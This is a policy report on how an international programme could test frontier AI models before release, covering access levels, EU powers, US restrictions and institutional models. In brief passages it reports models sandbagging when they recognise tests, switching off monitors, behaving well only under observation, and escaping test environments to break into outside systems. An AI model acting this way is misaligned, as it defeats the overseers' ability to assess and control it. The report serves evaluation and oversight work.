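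The committee writes standards and does no testing itself. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, such as by assigning responsibilities and reviewing risks. Independent auditors can certify that a company meets it, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. The certificate covers the company's management system, so a well-run company could hold one and still release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had found. Standards also take years to agree on, and a detailed test for a frontier model could be out of date before publication. The committee would help a joint programme more by standardising terms and reporting formats that change slowly.

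The OECD collects companies' own accounts of how they manage AI risks. In 2023 the G7 group of large democracies agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer the same questions about how they identify risks, test their systems and protect them from theft, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in the first year.

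Because the questions are the same for every company, readers can compare what companies claim and notice what they leave out. A joint programme could also use the answers to decide what to check. But the OECD does not test the models or inspect the companies, and companies can answer awkward questions vaguely.

### What the institutes have not tried together

The joint exercises avoided many of the difficulties of testing an unreleased model. At least six of the seven models that members tested in the main parts were open-weight. The seventh, the larger of the two agents, was presumably already on sale, since its developer had published claims about its languages. Individual national institutes have tested some models before release under agreements with the developers, but the network has not published a joint pre-release test.

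The exercises also produced little that needed to be kept secret, since most of the questions came from public benchmarks. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen needs questions and answers that are themselves dangerous, and the ten institutes have not shown that they can share such material safely. According to AISI, Canada's institute has proposed that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold hazardous details. That would keep those details out of public reports, but members would still have to decide which of them may see the withheld material.

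The institutes also worked without a company waiting for their results, and nobody had to decide within a few weeks whether a model was safe enough to release. They focused mainly on method and kept most of the scores anonymous, so no developer had reason to dispute a result or ask to delay its publication.

In the pilot, the three teams read one another's code and the model's answers, and so discovered why their maths scores differed. An unreleased model's answers could contain a company's secrets or working instructions for an attack, and an institute's agreement with the developer might forbid sharing them. Two institutes could then get different scores and have no way to find out why.

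## Could a joint programme get enough access to evaluate frontier models?

A joint programme could probably get enough access to test some frontier models before release if the developer and its home government both agreed, but it could not compel them to grant it. Of the bodies that test these models today, only the European Commission has a legal right to access, and it has been able to enforce that right only since August 2026. How much access the programme would need depends on what the evaluators want to find out.

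### What each level of access can answer

At the lowest level of access, evaluators query the released product as any customer can, which shows them what an ordinary user could get from it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that check questions and answers. If the product refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, evaluators can't tell whether the model could explain it without these safeguards.

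Testing a version of a model without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who got around them. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, both relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. If a model solved 60 of 100 hacking problems without safeguards but only three with them, an evaluator who had only the public version would report three, and governments would not learn how much that low score depended on the safeguards.

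Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples. Evaluators can use it to test how easily someone who stole the model could train away its refusals. They can also use it to look for hidden abilities, because a model may have learned to do badly when it recognises a test. If training on a few dozen sample answers raises its score sharply, the model probably had the ability already, since so few examples could not have taught it much.

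Internal records include the developer's own test results, incident reports and transcripts of the model's work inside the company. Evaluators who can only query the model can't find out whether staff have already seen it switch off a monitor, or whether the company left an unfavourable test out of its dossier. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposes that incident investigators read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

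A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Researchers with access to them can study the model's internal processing, for example to look for signs that it treats a task as a test, although these methods are still immature. They can also repeat an old test on exactly the same version of the model. Developers guard the weights closely because anyone with a stolen copy could run the model, but evaluators can do much of this work on the developer's own computers without taking a copy.

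A programme could learn a lot about misuse by testing a model's public version and a version without safeguards. Testing for loss of control requires more access, because a model might behave well only while someone is testing it. Evaluators would want to fine-tune the model and see internal records, and ideally have the weights too.

Even complete access would not make evaluation results a reliable forecast of a model's behaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that they are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

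### Who has access now

| Evaluator | Basis | Access | May the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | Voluntary arrangements since 2023 | Some models before release | Yes |
| American institute | Non-binding agreements since 2024 | Some models before and after release | Yes |
| European Commission's AI Office | AI Act, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Up to the level of the developer's employees | Only at the risk of a fine |
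| Embedded evaluators | Company pledges of September 2026 | Comparable to an employee's, at Anthropic | Yes |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Voluntary accord of September 2026 | Not settled by October 2026 | Yes |

In 2023, leading developers promised Britain early access to their models. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had provided it by June 2024, but that it was uncertain whether OpenAI had. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to their models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes these agreements as not legally binding.

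An evaluator without such arrangements can wait months for access, as the European Union did. In spring 2026 the Commission met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, the company's powerful hacking model, without getting access, although the British institute had already tested it. OpenAI offered the Commission its own cyber model without being asked (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). In September the EU's cybersecurity agency gained access to a later model, Mythos 5, three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

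The EU no longer has to rely only on developers' voluntary cooperation. The European Commission's *Article 92*, a guide to that part of the AI Act, explains that the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the developer's information is insufficient. Detailed rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can request the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, as well as every kind of access the developer's own employees have.

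The Commission can also make a developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise the developer could read the test questions and train its next model to answer them. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of global turnover.

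On 29 August the European Commission sent its first binding requests for information, including to some of the world's most advanced AI developers. The requests covered security and independent evaluations, among other subjects. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then test a model itself (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

A joint programme might be able to get access through these powers, because the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf and the programme's staff could apply. But the Commission looks at any contracts an expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, so a testing agreement with a developer might weaken their applications. The experts would also have to keep sensitive information confidential, which could prevent the programme from publishing its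 own report.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea. Anthropic says the evaluators will be able to observe training and speak to staff. It chose the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, as its first evaluator and will pay for the work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter, reported by Tom's Guide, that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. Their concern is reasonable, because Accenture's evaluators may be honest, but other parts of the firm could lose money if Anthropic disliked the findings.

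OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Even if OpenAI is right, fear of dismissal could discourage its staff from talking to evaluators, who depend on insiders to tell them which records to ask for.

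Under the White House accord of 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". This could be a joint programme, but the companies can also choose an evaluator that is more familiar or less demanding.

The Paris Call, a declaration that President Emmanuel Macron of France launched on 9 November, comes closer to what a joint programme would need. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Developers also promise to help qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and the framework is to draw on the work of the international network of institutes, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.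 Google, Meta, the United States and China did not (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

### When Washington blocked British testers

Even if a developer consents, its government can block access to a model. In June 2026 the Trump administration, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its most advanced models. To comply, the company took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline entirely (KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, according to Accascina, the US Department of Commerce let about a hundred American institutions use Anthropic's most capable model. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries or foreign companies a way around the restrictions (Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

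The administration then told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from pre-release testing by Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had judged them secure. Bloomberg reported this in September, and the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind. The block therefore lasted at least a week and a half, and probably longer.

The known effect was that Anthropic did not let the institute review Mythos 5.1 (LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Anthropic did not explain why. Missing one review may have done no harm, but Mythos is especially important to test because it is skilled at hacking.

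Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the reversal. Asked whether it would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* calls the American measure a request, so Washington may not have needed a formal order to stop the testing. It would be much easier for Washington to refuse a joint programme with Chinese or Russian staff than to refuse Britain, a close ally. An order like the one in June could exclude the programme's foreign staff even if they worked in the developer's California offices.

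The programme could reduce this risk by agreeing on terms with the home government as well as the developer. The terms might specify who could work on the tests and require a written reason for any refusal. The US government could still withdraw from the agreement, but it would have to do so openly, and other governments would know that a model had gone untested.

### One model, from submission to publication

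Suppose a Californian company plans to release a model called Heron. The company has an agreement with a joint programme whose mandate covers loss of control as well as misuse. No sectoral UN agency could offer a mandate that broad on its own.

When the company submits a model, it identifies the exact version, describes the safeguards and hands over a dossier of its own tests. The programme checks its evaluators for conflicts of interest, and the US government clears them to work on the model. The company and the programme agree on the level of access and on what would count as a serious finding.

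The evaluators then work on computers cut off from the internet, either at the company or at a national institute. They test Heron first without its safeguards and then with them, fine-tune a copy to look for hidden abilities, and read records from its training. A second team repeats the most important tests. In earlier joint exercises, the institutes found that small differences in method can change a score, so both teams keep the code and the model's answers.

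Suppose Heron completes 11 of 20 simulated network attacks without its safeguards and one with them. The evaluators report this result, the version they tested, how many attempts they allowed and anything the company did not let them see.

The company replies that one of the simulated networks contained an error that made the attack too easy. The evaluators agree and remove that attack. Heron had completed it, so Heron's result without safeguards becomes ten out of 19. The company also says it has improved a filter. The programme can publish this claim next to the finding, but it shouldn't change the result until someone has tested the new filter.

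Finally, the programme publishes a summary, but sends the working details of the attacks only to the company and the few officials who need them. Paris Call signatories have already agreed to put non-sensitive results into a shared public repository, according to ABC Color. The company still decides whether to release Heron, unless a government with the legal power to block the release does so.

The table gives a careful schedule and a fast one. The 21 days for the company's reply are the minimum the EU allows in a case that could lead to a fine. The other durations are assumptions.

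| Stage | Careful | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 14 days | 5 days |
| Secure testing | 28 days | 14 days |
| Finding | 7 days | 3 days |
| Company's reply | 21 days | 5 days |
| Publication | 7 days | 1 day |
| Total | 77 days | 28 days |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that a model spends a median of about seven weeks at the top of its capabilities index. The careful schedule takes 11 weeks. If testing began on the day of release, a typical leading model would lose the top place about four weeks before the report appeared. The report would still have some value because people would still be using the model, but it would come too late to affect the release.

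Testing before release avoids this problem only if the company waits. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, call for independent tests against agreed thresholds before any new system is released. For Heron, this could mean an 11-week delay while competitors release their own models. According to Haven, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico in 2024 that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

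The programme would also need several teams. If five developers each submitted four models a year, it would receive 20 submissions. The average number under evaluation at once would be:

careful schedule: 20 × 11 ÷ 52 ≈ 4.2 models

fast schedule: 20 × 4 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.5 models

The programme could save time by testing an early version while the company was still training the model, then running a shorter test on the final version. It could also warn the company and governments of a serious danger within days and publish the full report later. A two-week test would be most useful for known dangers with established tests, and would leave evaluators little time to investigate unexpected behaviour, such as signs that the model was deliberately underperforming.

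### Expertise and delegated tests

A programme run by UN agencies would start with few people able to evaluate frontier models. *AI Governance Beyond 2025* (Goel, Nilkanth and Singh, 2025) found a widespread lack of in-house AI expertise across UN agencies. This student report is based on desk research and only three interviews, but the UN's own white paper had already recommended building such expertise. Hiring would be difficult because leading researchers at private companies could earn nearly $1 million a year by 2024, according to Haven.

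The best solution is to delegate the tests to a national institute that already has access. It would run them under the programme's rules, and a second institute would check the most important results. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Britain has already offered its institute's expertise to the international effort and that Japan's prime minister has drawn attention to her country's. The joint programme would choose the methods, compare the results and report to countries that have no institute.

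Delegation solves much of the staffing problem, but it makes the programme dependent on a few governments. If the US government blocked the British institute again, the programme would lose its access too. Governments might also suspect an institute of being lenient towards its own country's companies. The programme could require at least one of the two testing institutes to be from outside the developer's country, although that country's government could still refuse.

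### Secrets, independence and liability

Heron's developer would worry that the evaluators might leak its weights or its plans. The evaluators would have secrets too, especially test questions about weapons. When OpenAI offered the Commission access to a model in May 2026, journalists asked how officials would keep it from people who might misuse it. A spokesperson promised necessary precautions but gave no details (The Decoder).

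The programme could leave the weights on the company's computers and send evaluators there. Logging is harder. The company needs a record in case someone steals the model, but that record would also reveal the test questions. A national institute could hold the logs under seal and open them only if both sides suspected a breach or an agreed arbitrator approved.

A joint programme would have an advantage over a consultancy because it would not be trying to sell the developer anything else. But it would still need an invitation to test the next model, and might soften a report to get one. Reliable funding would not remove this temptation. The programme should therefore publish the level of access it received for each model, any tests the developer refused to allow, and the name of any developer that declined to take part. Developers could still refuse, but customers and governments would know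 about it.

Staff at the companies would also need a safe way to report what evaluators had not seen. Under the Paris Call, governments plan to set up secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers (ABC Color). A joint programme could receive these reports and ask for the relevant records, but only national law can protect an employee from dismissal.

Liability is harder to deal with. Tom's Guide recounts how AI models escaped their test environments during evaluations in 2026 and broke into the systems of outside organisations. If this happened during a joint programme's test, the victims might be unable to sue, because the host organisation's immunity could protect the programme. Immunity has blocked victims' claims before. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and thousands of people died. Victims sued in New York, but in 2016 an American appeals court upheld the UN's immunity.

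The founders could agree in advance to waive immunity for damage caused by tests or to accept binding arbitration, and they could buy insurance. They should also decide who pays in each case. If the company's sealed test environment leaked, the company should pay, but if an evaluator had connected it to the internet by mistake, the programme should pay. Delegating to national institutes would also help, because victims could often sue an institute in its own country's courts.

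A mistaken finding could also cause losses. A false alarm might delay a release and cost the developer a lot of money, while a missed danger could give buyers false confidence. The company's right to reply would catch some errors and a second team would catch others, but neither would remove the risk.

### Why would a company submit a model?

Makers of medicines and ballast-water equipment often need an international evaluation to sell their products, but frontier AI companies do not yet need one to sell their models. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that companies should have to agree to the Paris Call's principles before they could enter a market. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had already signed (dpa-AFX). Such a requirement could persuade more companies to sign, but it would give them little reason to submit a model, because a company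 could agree to the principle of independent evaluation and then choose an evaluator it liked. The Call also has no announced timetable or penalties.

To make companies submit, governments would have to require evaluation and name the programme, or evaluators that follow its rules, as acceptable. The European Union could probably do this most easily because it already has powers over the models sold there and its fines are large enough to matter. A fine of 3 per cent of global turnover would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. A small country acting alone would have much less influence, since a developer might stop offering its newest model there.

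An American administration that resists foreign regulation would probably treat such a requirement as a trade barrier and might retaliate. But it has a commercial reason to accept some foreign testing. At the G7 summit in June, Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that Washington could cut it off at any moment (Japan Today). Foreign buyers might also want an evaluation by someone other than the American government before relying on an American model for a hospital or power grid.

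Companies might submit models voluntarily if one evaluation counted in many countries. Scale AI offered something similar in February 2025 in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, which said that developers could test a model once and share the results with a network of institutes. Scale was advertising its own service, and sharing a result does not oblige a government to accept it. Governments would have to agree to use the joint programme's report instead of repeating the tests, much as smaller medicines regulators rely on WHO's inspections.

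Some developers say they want common testing. At the G7 summit, Altman called for an international forum to establish "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and risks (KSAT). A standard that applied to every developer could suit OpenAI, because competitors could not gain time by skipping the tests. Altman's support is useful, but he did not commit OpenAI to accepting a finding that would delay its model.

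Governments could also use liability law. In the Paris Call, policymakers promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Governments could make developers pay for such harm but reduce the damages for a company that submitted its model for evaluation and acted on the findings. Insurers would then have a reason to ask for an evaluation before covering a developer. The reduction should apply only to dangers the evaluators tested for. Otherwise, a company whose model helped someone make a weapon could use a report on hacking to defend itself.

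Chinese developers would be harder to persuade. None signed the White House accord or was among the companies that signed in Paris on 9 November. A programme could still download and fine-tune their open-weight models and remove the safeguards. But it would not have the developers' internal records, and it could start only after release, when anyone who wanted to misuse the models could download them too.

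## Would a new agency or a network of national institutes do better?

A treaty agency could get stronger legal powers than a joint programme, but founding one would probably take years. The network of national institutes already has skilled testers, though it has no power over companies and no Chinese member. The most practical design may be for a small joint secretariat to set the methods and national institutes to run the tests.

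### An agency like the IAEA

The September 2026 call for control of frontier AI, led by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, left the form of any new institution open. Stubb would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within the UN, according to DCNews, a Romanian news site. He does not insist on this, because he doesn't want anyone to reject the idea just because it involves the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take it up, since both groups are more focused than the UN.

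The IAEA is attractive as a model because it has a legal right to inspect. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must let it check all their nuclear material. Operators keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they measure on site. Seals and cameras help detect tampering between visits. If someone diverts enough material for a bomb, the measurements should no longer match the accounts.

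AI has no close equivalent. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not show a loss. Inspectors could count the specialised chips in a data centre, which might help them notice a large training run that a company had not declared. They would still have to test the resulting model to learn whether it was dangerous.

Ryan Nabil, a technology-policy researcher in Washington, makes further objections in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*. Governments broadly agree that nuclear proliferation is harmful, but they still dispute the long-term risks of AI. Private companies also play a much larger part in AI than in nuclear energy. He adds that AI's ingredients are easier to obtain. This is less true of frontier models, which need computing power that only a few companies can afford. Having so few developers would, if anything, make inspection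 easier.

The political bargain behind the IAEA would be harder to repeat. The agency opened in 1957, but it got the right to inspect all of a country's nuclear material only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union supported that treaty because it discouraged other countries from getting the bomb and did not open their own arsenals to inspection. An AI agency would mostly inspect companies in the United States and China, so the two strongest states would have to accept inspections themselves.

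### A standards body without inspectors

In Foreign Affairs, Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a standards body without inspectors (Trager, 2026). It would be modelled on the international organisations for aviation, shipping and finance. His main example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration.

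FATF has 40 recommendations for fighting money laundering and related crimes, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to them, according to RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026). These jurisdictions periodically evaluate one another's compliance. A country that falls short can end up on a "grey list", which deters investment and makes banking with other economies more expensive. Banks largely cut off the few countries on FATF's harsher blacklist.

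Trager's AI body would work in much the same way. Members might agree, for example, that every state must require its developers to undergo outside safety evaluations. The body would read each country's laws, certify the countries that met the standard and name those that didn't. Members could then refuse to buy AI products from uncertified countries, or to sell them chips and chip-making equipment. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed an earlier version of this system, which they called jurisdictional certification. Trager now thinks governments could build the body within months.

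Trager is probably right that governments could found the body quickly. A ministerial declaration needs no ratification, and lawyers can read statutes without access to company secrets. But a law that requires evaluations does not guarantee good ones. FATF had a similar problem with countries that passed the right laws and did little to enforce them, and since 2013 its evaluators have also judged whether the laws work in practice. To do the same for AI, Trager's body would need people who can tell a thorough test of a model from a superficial one.

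FATF's sanctions also work best against countries that need foreign banks more than the banks need them. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on identifying who really owns a company, but it never went on the grey list. Wagman (2026), who spent years designing and evaluating FATF's standards, argues that they changed behaviour because the coalition behind them was wide enough that evaders had much to lose. An AI coalition without the United States would be much weaker, because so many leading developers are American.

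Trager expects the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do. He suggests the Netherlands could withhold its lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. Both countries depend on American military protection, so neither seems likely to do this to the United States for lacking a law on incident reports.

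In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, LaForge and Orr (2026) propose that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union open their combined markets only to companies that accept pre-release tests and independent audits. The 15 per cent minimum corporate tax that governments agreed through the OECD in 2021 suggests how this might go. President Trump withdrew American support in January 2025. The EU, Britain and Japan kept the tax, so a former OECD chief of staff is a little too gloomy in writing in IPS Journal that the effort then unravelled. But in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from much of the tax. An AI agreement with a similar exemption would miss most of the leading AI companies.

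The body Trager proposes and a joint programme could support each other. The programme could supply the reliable test reports the body would need, and the body could certify only countries that made their companies submit models to the programme.

### A network modelled on the internet

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, doubts that the world needs a new central institution. No single organisation runs the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries manage the supply of addresses, and the non-profit ICANN coordinates domain names.

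Internet security developed in a similar way. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, disrupted large parts of the early internet. An American centre opened to coordinate the response to such incidents, and teams for other networks, sectors and countries followed. In 1990 FIRST began as a forum where these teams could share what they knew. Komaitis proposes building up AI institutes in the same way, each close to the problems it understands, and connecting them through common methods. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a risk with a local language or public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

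The comparison with the internet is weakest on access. Security teams could study the Morris worm because it was on their own computers, but an unreleased model is on the developer's computers, so a researcher in Nairobi needs permission to study it. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. The internet was also more centralised than his account suggests, because ICANN managed the top level of the domain-name system under a contract with the American government until 2016.

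Komaitis also asks for secure ways to share sensitive findings, controlled access to models, and accreditation for institutes that can handle frontier systems. Someone has to organise all this. A member institute currently coordinates the network, but it would have a conflict of interest if it also decided whether it and its partners deserved accreditation. His network would therefore need some kind of central secretariat, even if much smaller than an agency.

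Spreading the tests among institutes has a security advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that an American evaluation body with pre-release access to every frontier laboratory would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. An international agency with the same access would have this problem too, and its staff would come from many more countries. In a network, a spy who got into one institute would probably learn about fewer models, but there would be more institutes to attack, and the weakest might be easy to get into.

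### Starting from the job to be done

Nabil would have each UN agency deal with AI in its own field. He argues that surveillance, autonomous weapons and economic development raise very different problems, and that UN members would struggle to agree on priorities across all of them. As evidence, he cites a non-binding UN resolution on autonomous weapons from autumn 2023, which five countries opposed and eight abstained on. However, 164 countries voted for the resolution, which weakens this evidence.

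Nabil's advice suits risks within one field, such as a faulty medical device, but not loss of control, which no sectoral agency has a clear mandate to cover. He accepts that some problems might eventually need a new institution, and loss of control could be one of them.

An IPS Journal article by a former OECD official argues that governments should first decide what an international AI body needs to do, then give it the expertise and money to do it. The article cites three bodies that governments set up quickly: the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s, FATF, and a forum on corporate tax avoidance. All three depended on the OECD. The energy agency is an autonomous body within the OECD, FATF has its secretariat at the OECD's headquarters, and the OECD runs the tax forum. So these precedents support a new body with borrowed offices and staff at least as much as one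 built from scratch.

The article's most useful precedent for an AI programme is the OECD's convention against bribing foreign officials. A technical body assesses each country, and members approve the assessment by "consensus minus one", so no single country, including the one assessed, can block it. Under the same rule, a developer's home government could not veto a joint programme's evaluation by itself.

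It is less clear who should represent each country. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works well because its members are officials with roughly the same responsibilities. According to the article, AI has no equivalent, since few countries have an AI ministry and none of those can investigate or punish companies. The heads of the national institutes come closest. They do similar work and already meet, although most have no power over companies either.

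In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues matched possible institutions to functions more systematically. They described a commission to build scientific consensus, a governance organisation to set standards and help states apply them, a partnership to develop and share advanced AI, and a joint research project on safety. Evaluation spans at least two of these, because researchers have to devise the tests and a governance organisation has to decide which results are serious. Nabil objects that the scheme takes too little account of the differences between fields such as arms control and trade. A more practical limit is that a list of functions can help founders decide to hire virologists, but not work out how to persuade Washington to give them access.

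### One institution or many?

These proposals follow an older debate about whether AI needs a central institution at all. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examined the question using the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. A central body has more political influence and avoids duplicate work. It also helps small states, which cannot afford to send delegates to dozens of forums. But it may be slow and hard to reform, and strict rules tend to put off the states it most needs. The paper concluded that the design details mattered a great deal, and that getting stuck with a bad central institution could be worse than fragmentation.

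*Global AI governance* (2024), by Huw Roberts and colleagues, argues that a powerful new international institution is unlikely because states compete over AI and disagree about priorities, and because many existing institutions work poorly. It recommends strengthening the existing institutions and improving coordination between them. The argument about competition is persuasive, but the argument about poor institutions also counts against the paper's remedy, because an organisation that already works badly may not improve when governments give it more to do. UNAIDS could not make its co-sponsors follow its board's decisions, even though they were capable organisations.

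According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), the search for a single global institution had faded by March 2024, and many people expected a set of overlapping bodies instead. The Finnish-Norwegian call has since revived the idea of a single institution. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become feasible only in a crisis. If so, governments would benefit from having methods and trained staff ready beforehand, whichever institution they chose.

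There is a case for governments deciding test methods centrally while having several institutes run the tests. If every institute used its own methods and thresholds, a developer could approach the most lenient one, and if only one institute ran tests, nobody else would be able to find its mistakes.

### Are existing bodies really faster?

Supporters of joint programmes often say that using existing organisations saves time. The table shows the time from a prominent official proposal to the first result that outsiders could use.

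| Body | How governments founded it | Proposal | Start of work | First working output | Time from proposal to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Treaty | December 1953, speech by President Eisenhower | July 1957 | Guide to handling radioactive materials, 1958 | About 5 years |
| Codex | Votes at FAO and WHO | October 1960, FAO conference for Europe | 1963 | First worldwide food standards, 1969 | About 9 years |
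| UNAIDS | UN resolution and agreement among six organisations | May 1993, World Health Assembly | January 1996 | Global HIV estimates, 1996 | About 3 years |
| FATF | G7 summit declaration | July 1989 | 1989 | 40 recommendations, April 1990 | 9 months |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Statement by ten governments and the EU | May 2024, Seoul summit | November 2024 | Pilot joint test, November 2024 | 6 months |

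These figures don't support the claim. The two joint programmes took about three and nine years, while the treaty agency took about five. The two fastest bodies were created without a treaty, but neither is a joint programme of international organisations.

Even the apparent advantage of informal bodies could be a coincidence. There are ten ways to pick two bodies out of five:

5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10

If the method of founding had no effect on speed, these two would still be the two fastest one time in ten. The evidence is weaker than that, because nobody picked the five at random and they had different jobs. Writing a safety guide is quicker than getting governments to agree on limits for food. The IAEA did not adopt its first rules for inspections until January 1961, seven years after Eisenhower's speech.

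The dates also involve judgement. Counting from 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, would add more than seven years to the IAEA's total. The network looks a little slower if counted from November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced the first institutes. All five bodies also started work, whereas a fair sample would include failures such as the International Trade Organization. Its charter was signed by 53 countries in 1948, but the organisation never came into existence because the US Congress would not approve the charter.

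Comparing two joint FAO/WHO bodies is more informative because they have the same parent organisations. A joint conference recommended an expert committee on food additives in September 1955, and the committee, JECFA, first met 15 months later, in December 1956. Codex took about nine years to produce its first standards because government delegates had to negotiate them. An AI programme in which scientists ran tests could probably begin much sooner than one in which governments negotiated every threshold.

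Governments can agree even a treaty quickly when the need is urgent. Arab oil producers began an embargo in October 1973, and governments signed the International Energy Agency's founding agreement in November 1974, applying it provisionally while their parliaments ratified it. A serious AI accident might prompt similar speed, but relying on this would probably be a mistake, since the governments writing the rules would also be dealing with the accident.

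### Washington, Beijing and the British plan

All these designs depend on what the United States and China will accept. Trump has dismissed international guardrails and said in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand", IPS Journal reports. Kratsios was warning against international regulation, but his remark is also a good argument for testing.

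In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials emphasised common rules and shared access to the technology, especially for developing countries. The proposal responds to many governments' fear that they will have to follow standards written by the few countries that build the models. But the United States would be very unlikely to accept evaluations from an organisation based in China. If such a body began testing models, companies and countries might end up with two rival sets of results.

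Britain will lead the G20 in 2027 and hopes to use it to bring the United States and China into an agreement. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use the presidency to secure guardrails against loss of control, but needs the support of both countries. Both are members, but the G20 leaves out most smaller states and has no permanent staff who could run tests.

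The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the compact's four aims: people can control AI and notice when it goes wrong, developers are open about risks, independent experts can check how those risks are managed, and the public benefits. Britain's AI Security Institute was due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December 2026.

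Some British officials expect the work to have two stages, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. Governments would first support standards that AI companies could largely police themselves. A formal global agreement would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it. Burnham wants an accord by the leaders' summit in November 2027 but has said the world can't wait until then to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

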